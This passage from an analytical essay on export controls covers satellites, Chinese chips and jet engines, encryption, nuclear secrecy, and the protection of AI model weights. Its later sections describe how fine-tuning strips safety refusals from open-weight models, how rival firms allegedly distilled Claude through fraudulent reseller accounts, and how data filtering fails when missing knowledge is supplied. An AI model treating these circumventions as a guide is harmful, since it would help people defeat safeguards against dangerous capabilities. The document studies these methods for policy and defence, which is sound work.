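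The revenue figures are also hard to interpret because manufacturers' revenue is counted in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Many satellites launched in 1996–98 were therefore sold under earlier arms-export rules, and some launched in 2002 were ordered too early to reflect the 1999 change. The contract figures avoid this lag, but they cover only seven months of a market with a few dozen orders a year, so a handful of lost deals could explain much of the drop.

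Still, the rules probably did cost American companies sales. In a study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales in 2003–06, equal to about 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales. Companies have an incentive to blame rules they dislike, but Chinese operators' refusal to buy from American companies is harder to dismiss. Parts suppliers may have suffered more lasting damage. Rick Fleeter, who founded the small-satellite maker AeroAstro, said in Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) that foreigners would not have developed their own star trackers and radios if America had been a more open supplier.

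The State Department found that the most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained controlled American parts, because several American suppliers had neglected to get licences. By 2013 its manufacturer had dropped the whole line.

### Why China's jet engine took decades

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to copy the most advanced weapon of the day. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, despite a late start and an admiral who had obstructed research on the necessary turbines. China began work on a stealth fighter to rival the American F-22 in the late 1990s. It commissioned the J-20 in 2017 without the engine the plane was designed for.

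China had far more help than Germany. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and it obtained the wreck of one, an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion on a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. The engine exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later the engineers reportedly still did not know why.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the difficulty of copying advanced weapons to their complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s, and each can interfere with the others. Blueprints leave out much of what the builders know. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and the experienced staff had left. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its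 Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli says that determination cannot replace the years of practice. He is responding to what he describes as political scientists' most common objection, that a determined government will find a way.

China eventually produced the engine it intended for the J-20, the WS-15. Defense Magazine's *Chinese J-20 Stealth Fighter Completes Key WS-15 Engine Flight* dates its development to the 1990s and says the manufacturer announced series production in March 2023. Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* describes a photograph of what appears to be a production aircraft with the engine fitted. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* says the engine's reliability in service is unproven. The F-22 entered service in 2005, so China fielded a stealth fighter with its intended engine roughly two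 decades after the United States did.

Two cases cannot establish a general law, and Germany already had excellent steel and chemical industries. Complexity also protects a supplier only if the buyer needs something that complex. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that many of the military technologies people worry about, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master than stealth fighters.

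### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Soviet propellers

A buyer does not need a substitute if one supplier is still willing to sell. During the Cold War, the United States, 14 other NATO members and Japan agreed through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. They banned the sale of milling machines whose cutting tools could move along more than two axes at once, because such machines can shape quiet submarine propellers.

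King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB bought eight computer-guided machines. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to supply four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million in 1981 and four five-axis ones for $10.7 million in 1983. It told Japan's trade ministry that the nine-axis machines were a permitted two-axis model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided the machines and told its own government that they were for less sophisticated equipment. The whole order went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

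These sales became public in 1987, after the machines had been running for several years. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, several times the value of the sales. But that penalty could deter only sellers who expected to be caught. The court fined the company about $15,700. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, prosecutors could charge the company only over later shipments of parts and software, because the time limit for charges over the machines had passed.

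Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be much use. American officials also contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale. If they became quieter before it, the Soviet Union already had another way to make quiet propellers.

The Soviet Union had found other sellers. Norwegian police reported that, over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold it 140 advanced milling machines fitted with Kongsberg's controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* lists seven suspected manufacturers in five countries. Any one of them could defeat CoCom's controls by agreeing to supply the Soviet navy. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, used to make the most advanced chips, are easier to withhold because only ASML sells them.

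### Huawei's chips

Huawei's AI chips were once competitive with Nvidia's. The next table uses specifications from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

| Year | Nvidia's leading chip | Huawei's leading chip | Nvidia's speed relative to Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | V100: 125 | 910A: 256 | 0.5 times |
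| 2020 | A100: 312 | 910A: 256 | 1.2 times |
| 2022 | H100: 989 | 910B: 376 | 2.6 times |
| 2024 | B200: 2,250 | 910C: 752 | 3.0 times |

The gap in rated speed between Chinese chips and Nvidia's has widened since 2020, when the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC and Nvidia went on to use TSMC's newer manufacturing processes. In July 2026 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, put Nvidia's lead at about four times. Blablová and Rahman say the gap has narrowed from about tenfold to threefold, which is true if one starts in 2018, the year before Huawei entered the market. Rated speed is only part of a chip's value, but the widening since 2020 suggests that losing access to foreign factories slowed Huawei down.

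Huawei also kept using TSMC's factories for a while without permission. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million 910B dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for companies secretly acting for Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has acquired about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. A 910C contains two 910B dies, so these chips would contain about 1.9 million dies in total. Some of TSMC's dies must have failed, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, certainly made some of the dies in these chips. Still, much of what analysts count as Chinese production may have come from Taiwan.

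The totals for 2026 are a better test of SMIC, since TSMC stopped those shipments. Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips that year, roughly twice as many as in 2025, with half of them from its new 950 series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected sales of about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion. These are projections based partly on orders, but they describe large-scale production. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei brought forward the launch of a future training chip and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

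SMIC's factories are the bottleneck. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns by exposing each wafer several times with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In 2025 fewer than half of its most advanced chips reportedly worked, against 90 per cent at TSMC for a comparable process, so it needed nearly twice as many wafers for the same output. Chinese manufacturers plan to increase advanced wafer production from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, expects the capacity shortage to last through 2028 and ease considerably within five years.

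### Memory and lithography

Huawei's processors also need high-bandwidth memory, another input that the United States restricts. China's main hope for making it is CXMT, founded in 2016, which already mass-produces ordinary memory chips, but stacking them into high-bandwidth memory is harder. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that CXMT might make about two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C processor uses eight, so that would be enough for only 250,000 processors. Huawei has announced high-bandwidth memory of its own design for the 950 series, but this does not add to the factory capacity available to make it.

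China's lithography machines are at an earlier stage. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV, for limited commercial use. They could eventually replace the foreign machines SMIC depends on, but would not give SMIC EUV.

As far as public reports show, nobody in China has made a working chip with a home-built EUV machine. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. The team built it partly from second-hand components, and it produced EUV light. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

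In 2026 the Chinese company Landau Flint exhibited a separate prototype EUV light source. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that staff expected series production in three to five years. The company claims its low-power model produces more than 15 watts, but commercial machines need hundreds. A factory also needs extremely precise mirrors and a machine that runs reliably for months. Analysts cited by 聯合新聞網 think China will need at least ten years to match current technology, and the most pessimistic say fifty. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date.

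### Did the controls start the drive?

China wanted its own chips long before the broad controls of October 2022. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness, and Huawei released its 910A AI chip three years before the controls. The controls therefore cannot have started China's drive to make its own chips, though they may have accelerated it.

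Washington's chip controls seem to have changed what Chinese customers bought more than what the Chinese government paid for. More than 90 per cent of the 130 Chinese language models that Blablová and Rahman examined from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware, despite years of subsidies for Chinese alternatives. Chinese developers disliked Huawei's software, which crashed often and had poor documentation. In April 2026, however, DeepSeek released a model optimised for Huawei's chips, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their cloud services within hours. Such optimisation makes Huawei's chips more useful to the next customer, and it will remain even if Washington relaxes the controls.

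Beijing discouraged purchases from Nvidia, which created part of Huawei's guaranteed market. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly called those who refused Chinese chips traitors. China's policy was partly a response to American policy. Ding and others had taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" product.

American controls on chips create demand for Huawei's chips, but the controls on chipmaking equipment stop Huawei from meeting it. Had the United States restricted only chips, Huawei could have met the extra demand with foreign machines, and Nvidia's complaint would be much stronger. Together, the controls will probably let China do without American chips sooner, but leave it with less computing power until then. The research firm Bernstein estimated that China's AI computing power was 14 per cent of America's in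 2025 and would still be far behind in 2030.

### China restricts rare earths

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and much else. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad new tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.

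In October China announced much broader rules, some of which covered foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. These closely resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A country that restricts inputs may have to give up some of its controls if its target also controls an input.

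In 2010 China cut its export quotas for rare earths, and shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices of several rare earths rose about tenfold. Manufacturers redesigned products to use less of them. Japan put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian producer, and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60. An American company, Molycorp, reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, but prices collapsed once supplies resumed, and the company went bankrupt in 2015.

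Molycorp's failure helps explain why the world still depended on China fifteen years later. The market for rare earths is small, and a new refinery that is profitable during a shortage may not survive when cheap Chinese supplies return. In July 2025, to protect MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, from a similar collapse, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, at nearly twice the market price at the time.

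## Data, designs and software: inputs that can be copied

A country denied a computer program needs only one copy to get around the restriction, whereas Japan needed years to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. Copying a file costs almost nothing, and the owner still has the original, so may never notice that it was copied. A leaked file can also supply everyone, unlike a smuggled chip, which serves one buyer at a time. A government cannot recall the file, because it would have to find and erase every copy.

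A secret is therefore only as safe as the least reliable person who holds it. Suppose n people can copy some information, and each has a probability p of leaking it in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that it stays secret for t years is

(1 − p)^(nt)

If each person who holds a secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in any year, a secret shared by 20 people has a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years. If 1,000 people share it, the chance is below 1 per cent. Real people do not leak independently, and guards and searches make each person less likely to leak, but the number of holders still matters a great deal. Selling a product usually increases that number, which makes any secret the product contains harder to keep.

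Owners can still protect some information by showing it to very few people, or by keeping a program on their own computers and selling only its output. A leak also does less harm if readers need a scarce material to act on it. Encryption software had none of these protections once ordinary computers could run it.

### Export-grade encryption

Until the 1970s, the main users of encryption were armies and spies. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open line. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on such research. The committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie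 and Landau, 2005) describes how the government then turned to export controls, which gave it influence over products even though it could not stop publication.

The State Department treated encryption as a munition. Each export needed its own licence naming the final customer, and companies that sold software through dealers often did not know who that was.

Officials judged a product by the length of its key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all takes twice as long. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could try all of the about a trillion possible 40-bit keys in roughly a month. The limit then rose in steps.

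| Date | What companies could export fairly easily | Possible keys, compared with 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Approved products with keys of up to 40 bits | The same |
| 1997–98 | 56-bit products, if the maker promised to develop a way to recover customers' keys | 65,536 times as many |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise | 65,536 times as many |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one government review | No limit |

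A 56-bit key would have taken the 1992 computer over 5,000 years to find, but the search is easy to divide among many processors. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found such a key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government let companies export 56-bit products freely. By then customers wanted 128-bit products, which seemed to cost no more to build or run.

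Faster computers had made the fixed limits on supercomputer exports too strict for sellers. They also made the strongest encryption that a company could export easier to break every year, so the fixed limits on encryption left buyers with products that were too weak.

Meanwhile, anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it free. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, had written an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), whose keys were far longer than export rules allowed. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts that PGP reached users abroad although it was posted only on American sites. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case.

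### Source code in court

The export rules treated the same text differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a disk of the programs printed in it. The department said the book could be exported freely but the disk was subject to strict controls. MIT Press used this difference to publish PGP's source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as a book. It printed the code in a typeface that scanners could read easily, so that it could be turned back into a working file, and the government did not object.

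Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him that he needed a licence, at first even for the academic paper describing it. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge agreed that source code is speech. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for him, holding that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, and an applicant could not challenge the refusal in court.

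This victory did not last. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 a judge found he lacked standing to sue. The government thus avoided a Supreme Court ruling that might have struck down its controls on source code.

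American courts have never finally settled whether the government can require a licence to publish software. Requiring a licence to publish an AI model's weights would raise a similar question. The case for treating weights as speech looks weaker than the case for source code, because another programmer can read the method that source code expresses, while nobody can read a model's billions of numbers in that way.

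### What the encryption controls delayed

By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or selling encryption products, which were on average about as good as American ones. Kehl and her co-authors, who favour strong encryption, cite this as evidence that the controls no longer worked. Yet Diffie and Landau, who also opposed the controls, judge that they succeeded for forty of their fifty years.

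For most of those forty years, few people outside governments wanted encryption, and a small number of firms supplied it as special equipment, so the control worked more like one on machines than one on information. The 1990s are a better test of whether a government can restrict software. In that decade the control delayed the ordinary use of encryption but did not keep it from anyone determined to have it.

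The delay also affected the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the inferior product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone.

The NSA gained from every year that popular software left messages unprotected, even though a careful spy could have used PGP throughout. Its equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. If few people encrypt their messages, the encrypted ones stand out, but if many do, even weak encryption overloads the system. We cannot tell how long the controls delayed general encryption, because online shopping and banking, which created much of the demand for it, only took off in the mid-1990s.

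The costs are just as uncertain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that American companies would lose between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, but the government abandoned most of the controls before anyone could check the projection. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described the controls as pitting signals intelligence against the security needs of American business. Its panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. This conclusion carries some weight because many of the panel's sixteen members were former officials and thirteen had security clearances.

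Software written to comply with encryption export rules remained in use after the rules ended. In 2015, 8.4 per cent of the million most popular web domains were still vulnerable to an attack that forced a visitor's connection to use weaker, export-grade encryption.

### Nuclear secrets

Nuclear secrecy has lasted longer than the encryption controls, partly because a bomb design is of little use without fissile material. But parts of it ended quickly. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, which explained the principles of the atomic bomb but left out the technical details. *Dreams of Declassification* (Kleemans, 2023) traces what scientists in Norway and the Netherlands managed to do with that information.

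Jacob Kistemaker, a young Dutch physicist, had the Smyth Report for 24 hours and read it through the night. He later recalled that some European physicists found breaking the secrecy a great challenge. By 1953 he had built a small device for enriching uranium. In 1946 two Norwegians, Gunnar Randers and Odd Dahl, toured American universities and questioned veterans of the wartime bomb project, including the reactor designer Enrico Fermi. They came home convinced they could build a small reactor.

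The Norwegians had nearly finished their reactor by early 1950, when the United States still classified most features of reactor design, but they lacked uranium. The Dutch had ten tons of uranium oxide that they had hidden during the war, so the two countries joined forces and started the reactor in July 1951. The shortage of uranium seems to have delayed the Norwegians more than the shortage of information.

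American, British and Canadian officials had foreseen this. At a 1948 conference they considered a warning that "even perfect secrecy does not preserve a scientific fact for an indefinite time". Once a competent enemy has found the fact independently, secrecy slows down only the country that keeps the secret and its friends. In 1950 the three governments decided to declassify small research reactors, partly because France and Norway had shown they could manage without the information.

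Bomb designs leaked too. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. American physicists worked out the two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1951, and its principle stayed out of public print until 1979, when the journalist Howard Morland pieced it together for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government went to court to stop the article but dropped the case after another account appeared. Classification had kept the idea from the public for 28 years, but by then the states trying hardest to find it, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France, had all built hydrogen bombs.

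The United States still classifies much of the engineering of nuclear weapons, such as exact dimensions and materials. A new nuclear state has to work these out for itself, which takes time, though nobody outside such a programme can say how much. This information has been easier to keep secret than encryption because fewer people need it and they work at guarded sites. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to spread it, whereas software companies in the 1990s wanted to sell encryption to their customers.

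A government that cannot take back a secret may still be able to mislead the people looking for it. From 1953, the Dutch, Norwegian, British and American intelligence services passed false information to the Soviet Union through Teun Barendregt, a Dutch chemist working with the joint reactor team. To make the false information believable, the Americans gave him genuine secret documents that they were about to declassify, and delayed their release by six months so that he could hand them over first. Barendregt complained that the false material was poor, and it is unclear whether the operation slowed any Soviet work.

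### Published and stolen weights

An AI model's abilities can spread in three ways. The developer can publish the weights, a thief can steal them, or a competitor can distil the model by training its own model on the original's answers.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing its weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that existing protections consistently fail after several hundred steps of such training or fewer. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a company that guards its own weights keeps a given capability from small groups only until someone else publishes a comparable model.

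Weights shared with a limited group have also leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and within two weeks somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

Model weights are easier to protect than a bomb design in one respect, because they are too large to memorise or write down. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited the traffic leaving those servers to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 100 days, leaving more time to detect it. Such a limit is harder to set for a model with millions of users, because the servers must also send out its answers.

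Stolen weights also lose value quickly. A thief who takes a leading model saves the cost of training it, but open models may match it within the year. A rival state competing at the frontier would have to steal repeatedly, which gives the developer more chances to catch it, while a terrorist group that needs one particular capability would have to succeed only once.

### Distillation

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, does not require access to the original model's weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time.

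| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, coordinating software tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

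The same month, OpenAI complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. These accusations all come from one side of the dispute. Anthropic competes with the three companies and campaigns for chip controls, so it has a reason to attribute their progress to copying.

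Distillation is also common and often legitimate, as Anthropic acknowledges, since developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's complaint is that these companies broke its terms of service and evaded its ban on Chinese customers. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, places it in a long argument about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. AI developers have trained on other people's books and websites without asking, which weakens their claim to sympathy but does not affect whether distillation undermines the chip controls.

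The amount of text involved looks small. If each of the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3 per cent of the more than ten trillion used to train a leading model. DeepSeek's share would be a hundredth of that total. On these figures, nobody could have built a whole model from Claude's answers.

However, distillers mostly want examples for the later stages of training, which need far less text. In January 2025 DeepSeek published small models that reasoned much better after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its larger model, R1. By that standard, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have mattered a great deal, while DeepSeek's 150,000 probably made a modest difference. Anthropic does not report how much any of the models improved, so outsiders cannot tell how far behind the companies would have been without Claude.

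Anthropic concludes that distillation undermines export controls by giving Chinese companies a cheaper way to catch up. This seems right, because part of the yearly fall in followers' costs comes from learning from the leaders' models. Anthropic also concludes that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because a company still needs advanced chips to do it at scale. That is true of a company trying to match the leaders, but much less true of a small group adapting an open model, which needs only a few chips.

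Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, since the competitor can leave refusals out of the training data. The competitor's model might still be safe if it added its own safeguards, but Anthropic's post includes no tests of whether the three companies did.

A company whose model is being distilled still controls access to it and can see every request, unlike a company whose weights have leaked. It can screen requests much as a DNA supplier screens orders, but a single request reveals less than a DNA order does. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis, which any business might send. The prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A developer can look for such patterns, check customers' identities and hide the model's intermediate reasoning,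 although honest customers may find that reasoning useful. These measures don't help with open-weight models, which anyone can distil in private.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Thousands of websites and libraries already hold training data, so no government could keep it from a determined developer. But a developer can leave some of it out. If a model never learns a dangerous subject, a user who downloads the weights has no hidden knowledge to recover and must teach the model that subject from scratch.

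O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on biology with potentially dangerous uses. A program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. A strict filter removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In a looser version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

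The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. They did much worse on questions about the biology that had been filtered out, and no better than chance when they could not compare a list of possible answers. The questions covered harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, so the experiment measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

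The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after initial training could withstand. The gap in the filtered models' knowledge also remained when the researchers trained them on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, which quickly wore down the other protections.

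This result is impressive, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour per chip. A group with $10,000 could afford a hundred times as much training, and the experiment does not show whether the gap would remain after that much training.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information along with the question, because the models could use a passage about a subject they had never learned. Adding a defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need much help from a model. That is reassuring for simple facts, but less so for a long project in which the model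 has to connect many passages that a beginner would not understand.

They also tried a version of the Cold War trick with false documents. They had another AI model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then added the altered papers to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

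Filtering training data protects only the models whose developers do it. One capable open model trained on unfiltered data would give attackers the knowledge that filtered models lack, and some companies will not want their models to lose useful knowledge of biology. This loss is easier to manage in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that its owner could let trusted scientists connect the model to a database of the missing material, while other customers use the model without that database.

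### Restricting biological data

In proposals published in 2026, biosecurity researchers suggested extending this distinction between users to the data itself. They would sort biological data into levels, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories. Nearly all data would stay open. Scientists would have to apply for access to the small part that could most help an AI model design a more dangerous pathogen, and at the highest levels they might have to work with it on secure computers.

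Medicine has had a similar system since 2007, when scientists began applying to the US National Institutes of Health for access to many collections of individual people's genetic data. That system protects patients' privacy, and it still serves that purpose after an occasional leak. But a single leak of dangerous pathogen data could defeat the purpose of restricting it, because one copy might be enough to train a model that anyone can download.

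Controls of this kind would work best on data that has not yet been produced. The most worrying results come from laboratory experiments that measure how changes to a pathogen affect its behaviour, and few laboratories have the staff and containment facilities to do them. Funders and journals could set conditions before such results are published. The burden would fall on vaccine researchers, who need some of the same results, often urgently during an outbreak.

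Some developers of biological AI have voluntarily left data out of training. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, was trained on genomes from a wide range of organisms. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, and in their tests the model performed poorly on them. But they also published the model's weights, and when other researchers trained a copy further on genomes of the excluded kind, it gained part of the missing ability.

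The gap in Evo 2 was therefore easier to repair than results from language models might suggest, possibly because much of what a model learns from other genomes also applies to viruses. The genomes needed to repair it were easy to find because they have been accumulating in public databases for decades.

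## Expertise: restricting what people know how to do

Evo 2 regained some of its missing ability after a little further training, but people take longer to teach. A student can download a virus's genome in a minute but may need months of practice to keep cells alive long enough to grow the virus.

Much of what she lacks is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and personal contact because documents do not fully convey it. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write a manual that would teach someone else to ride. The need for tacit knowledge can slow a technology's spread even when every relevant document is public, because a newcomer has to find a teacher or repeat the trial and error. This knowledge can also die out if nobody practises it.

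A government can try to exploit the difficulty of learning without experts by stopping its own from working for rivals. It can also simply rely on that difficulty, as people often do when they judge how likely terrorists are to make a biological weapon.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb if designers stopped work and trained no successors. In their view, a later generation could not copy the old weapons from the surviving papers alone and would have to repeat much of the invention. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives a fuller version of the argument and suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough.

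By early 1943, physicists understood the theory of an atomic bomb fairly well. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought building the weapon would be easy once somebody had produced the plutonium. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

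MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs explained 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. They relied on judgment for what the programs could not explain. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the measured explosive power. One designer had tried and failed to put this judgment into a classified textbook. A new recruit took about five years to become useful, and the United States had only about fifty good designers.

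The Soviet Union's first bomb is their best evidence that a design on paper is not enough. The spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, yet the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. When the scientist in charge, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. He later said his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. But some of the four years went on building reactors and producing plutonium, so missing skill cannot explain the whole delay.

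MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the designers they interviewed were campaigning against a ban on nuclear testing, and that it helped their case to say computers could not replace experience. The designers also worked on compact weapons with little margin for error, whereas the physics of a larger, simpler bomb allows more error.

First nuclear tests outside the United States are also hard to explain with the theory. When MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing in the mid-1990s, every other country known to have tested a bomb seemed to have succeeded at its first attempt, mostly without much contact with an earlier team. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took about five years to go from starting its own programme to testing a bomb. France also took about five years, without that advantage. North Korea's first test, in 2006, fits the theory better, because the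 country had announced a yield of about four kilotons and the bomb produced less than one.

In a US government experiment in the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. According to the magazine Nautilus, the laboratory chose them because they lacked knowledge of nuclear weapons. They produced a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. But they worked only on paper, and much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe lies in making the parts.

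MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a later generation would know that a bomb was possible and roughly how hard it was to build, that civilian nuclear power and other military industries would preserve some of the necessary skills, and that a crude weapon might need less skill than the ones their interviewees designed. Their claim is therefore much narrower than the word "uninvention" implies, but the narrower claim is plausible, given the trouble the United States had in remaking its own warhead material. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) builds on the idea by treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole weapons industry.

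### Britain bans its artisans from leaving

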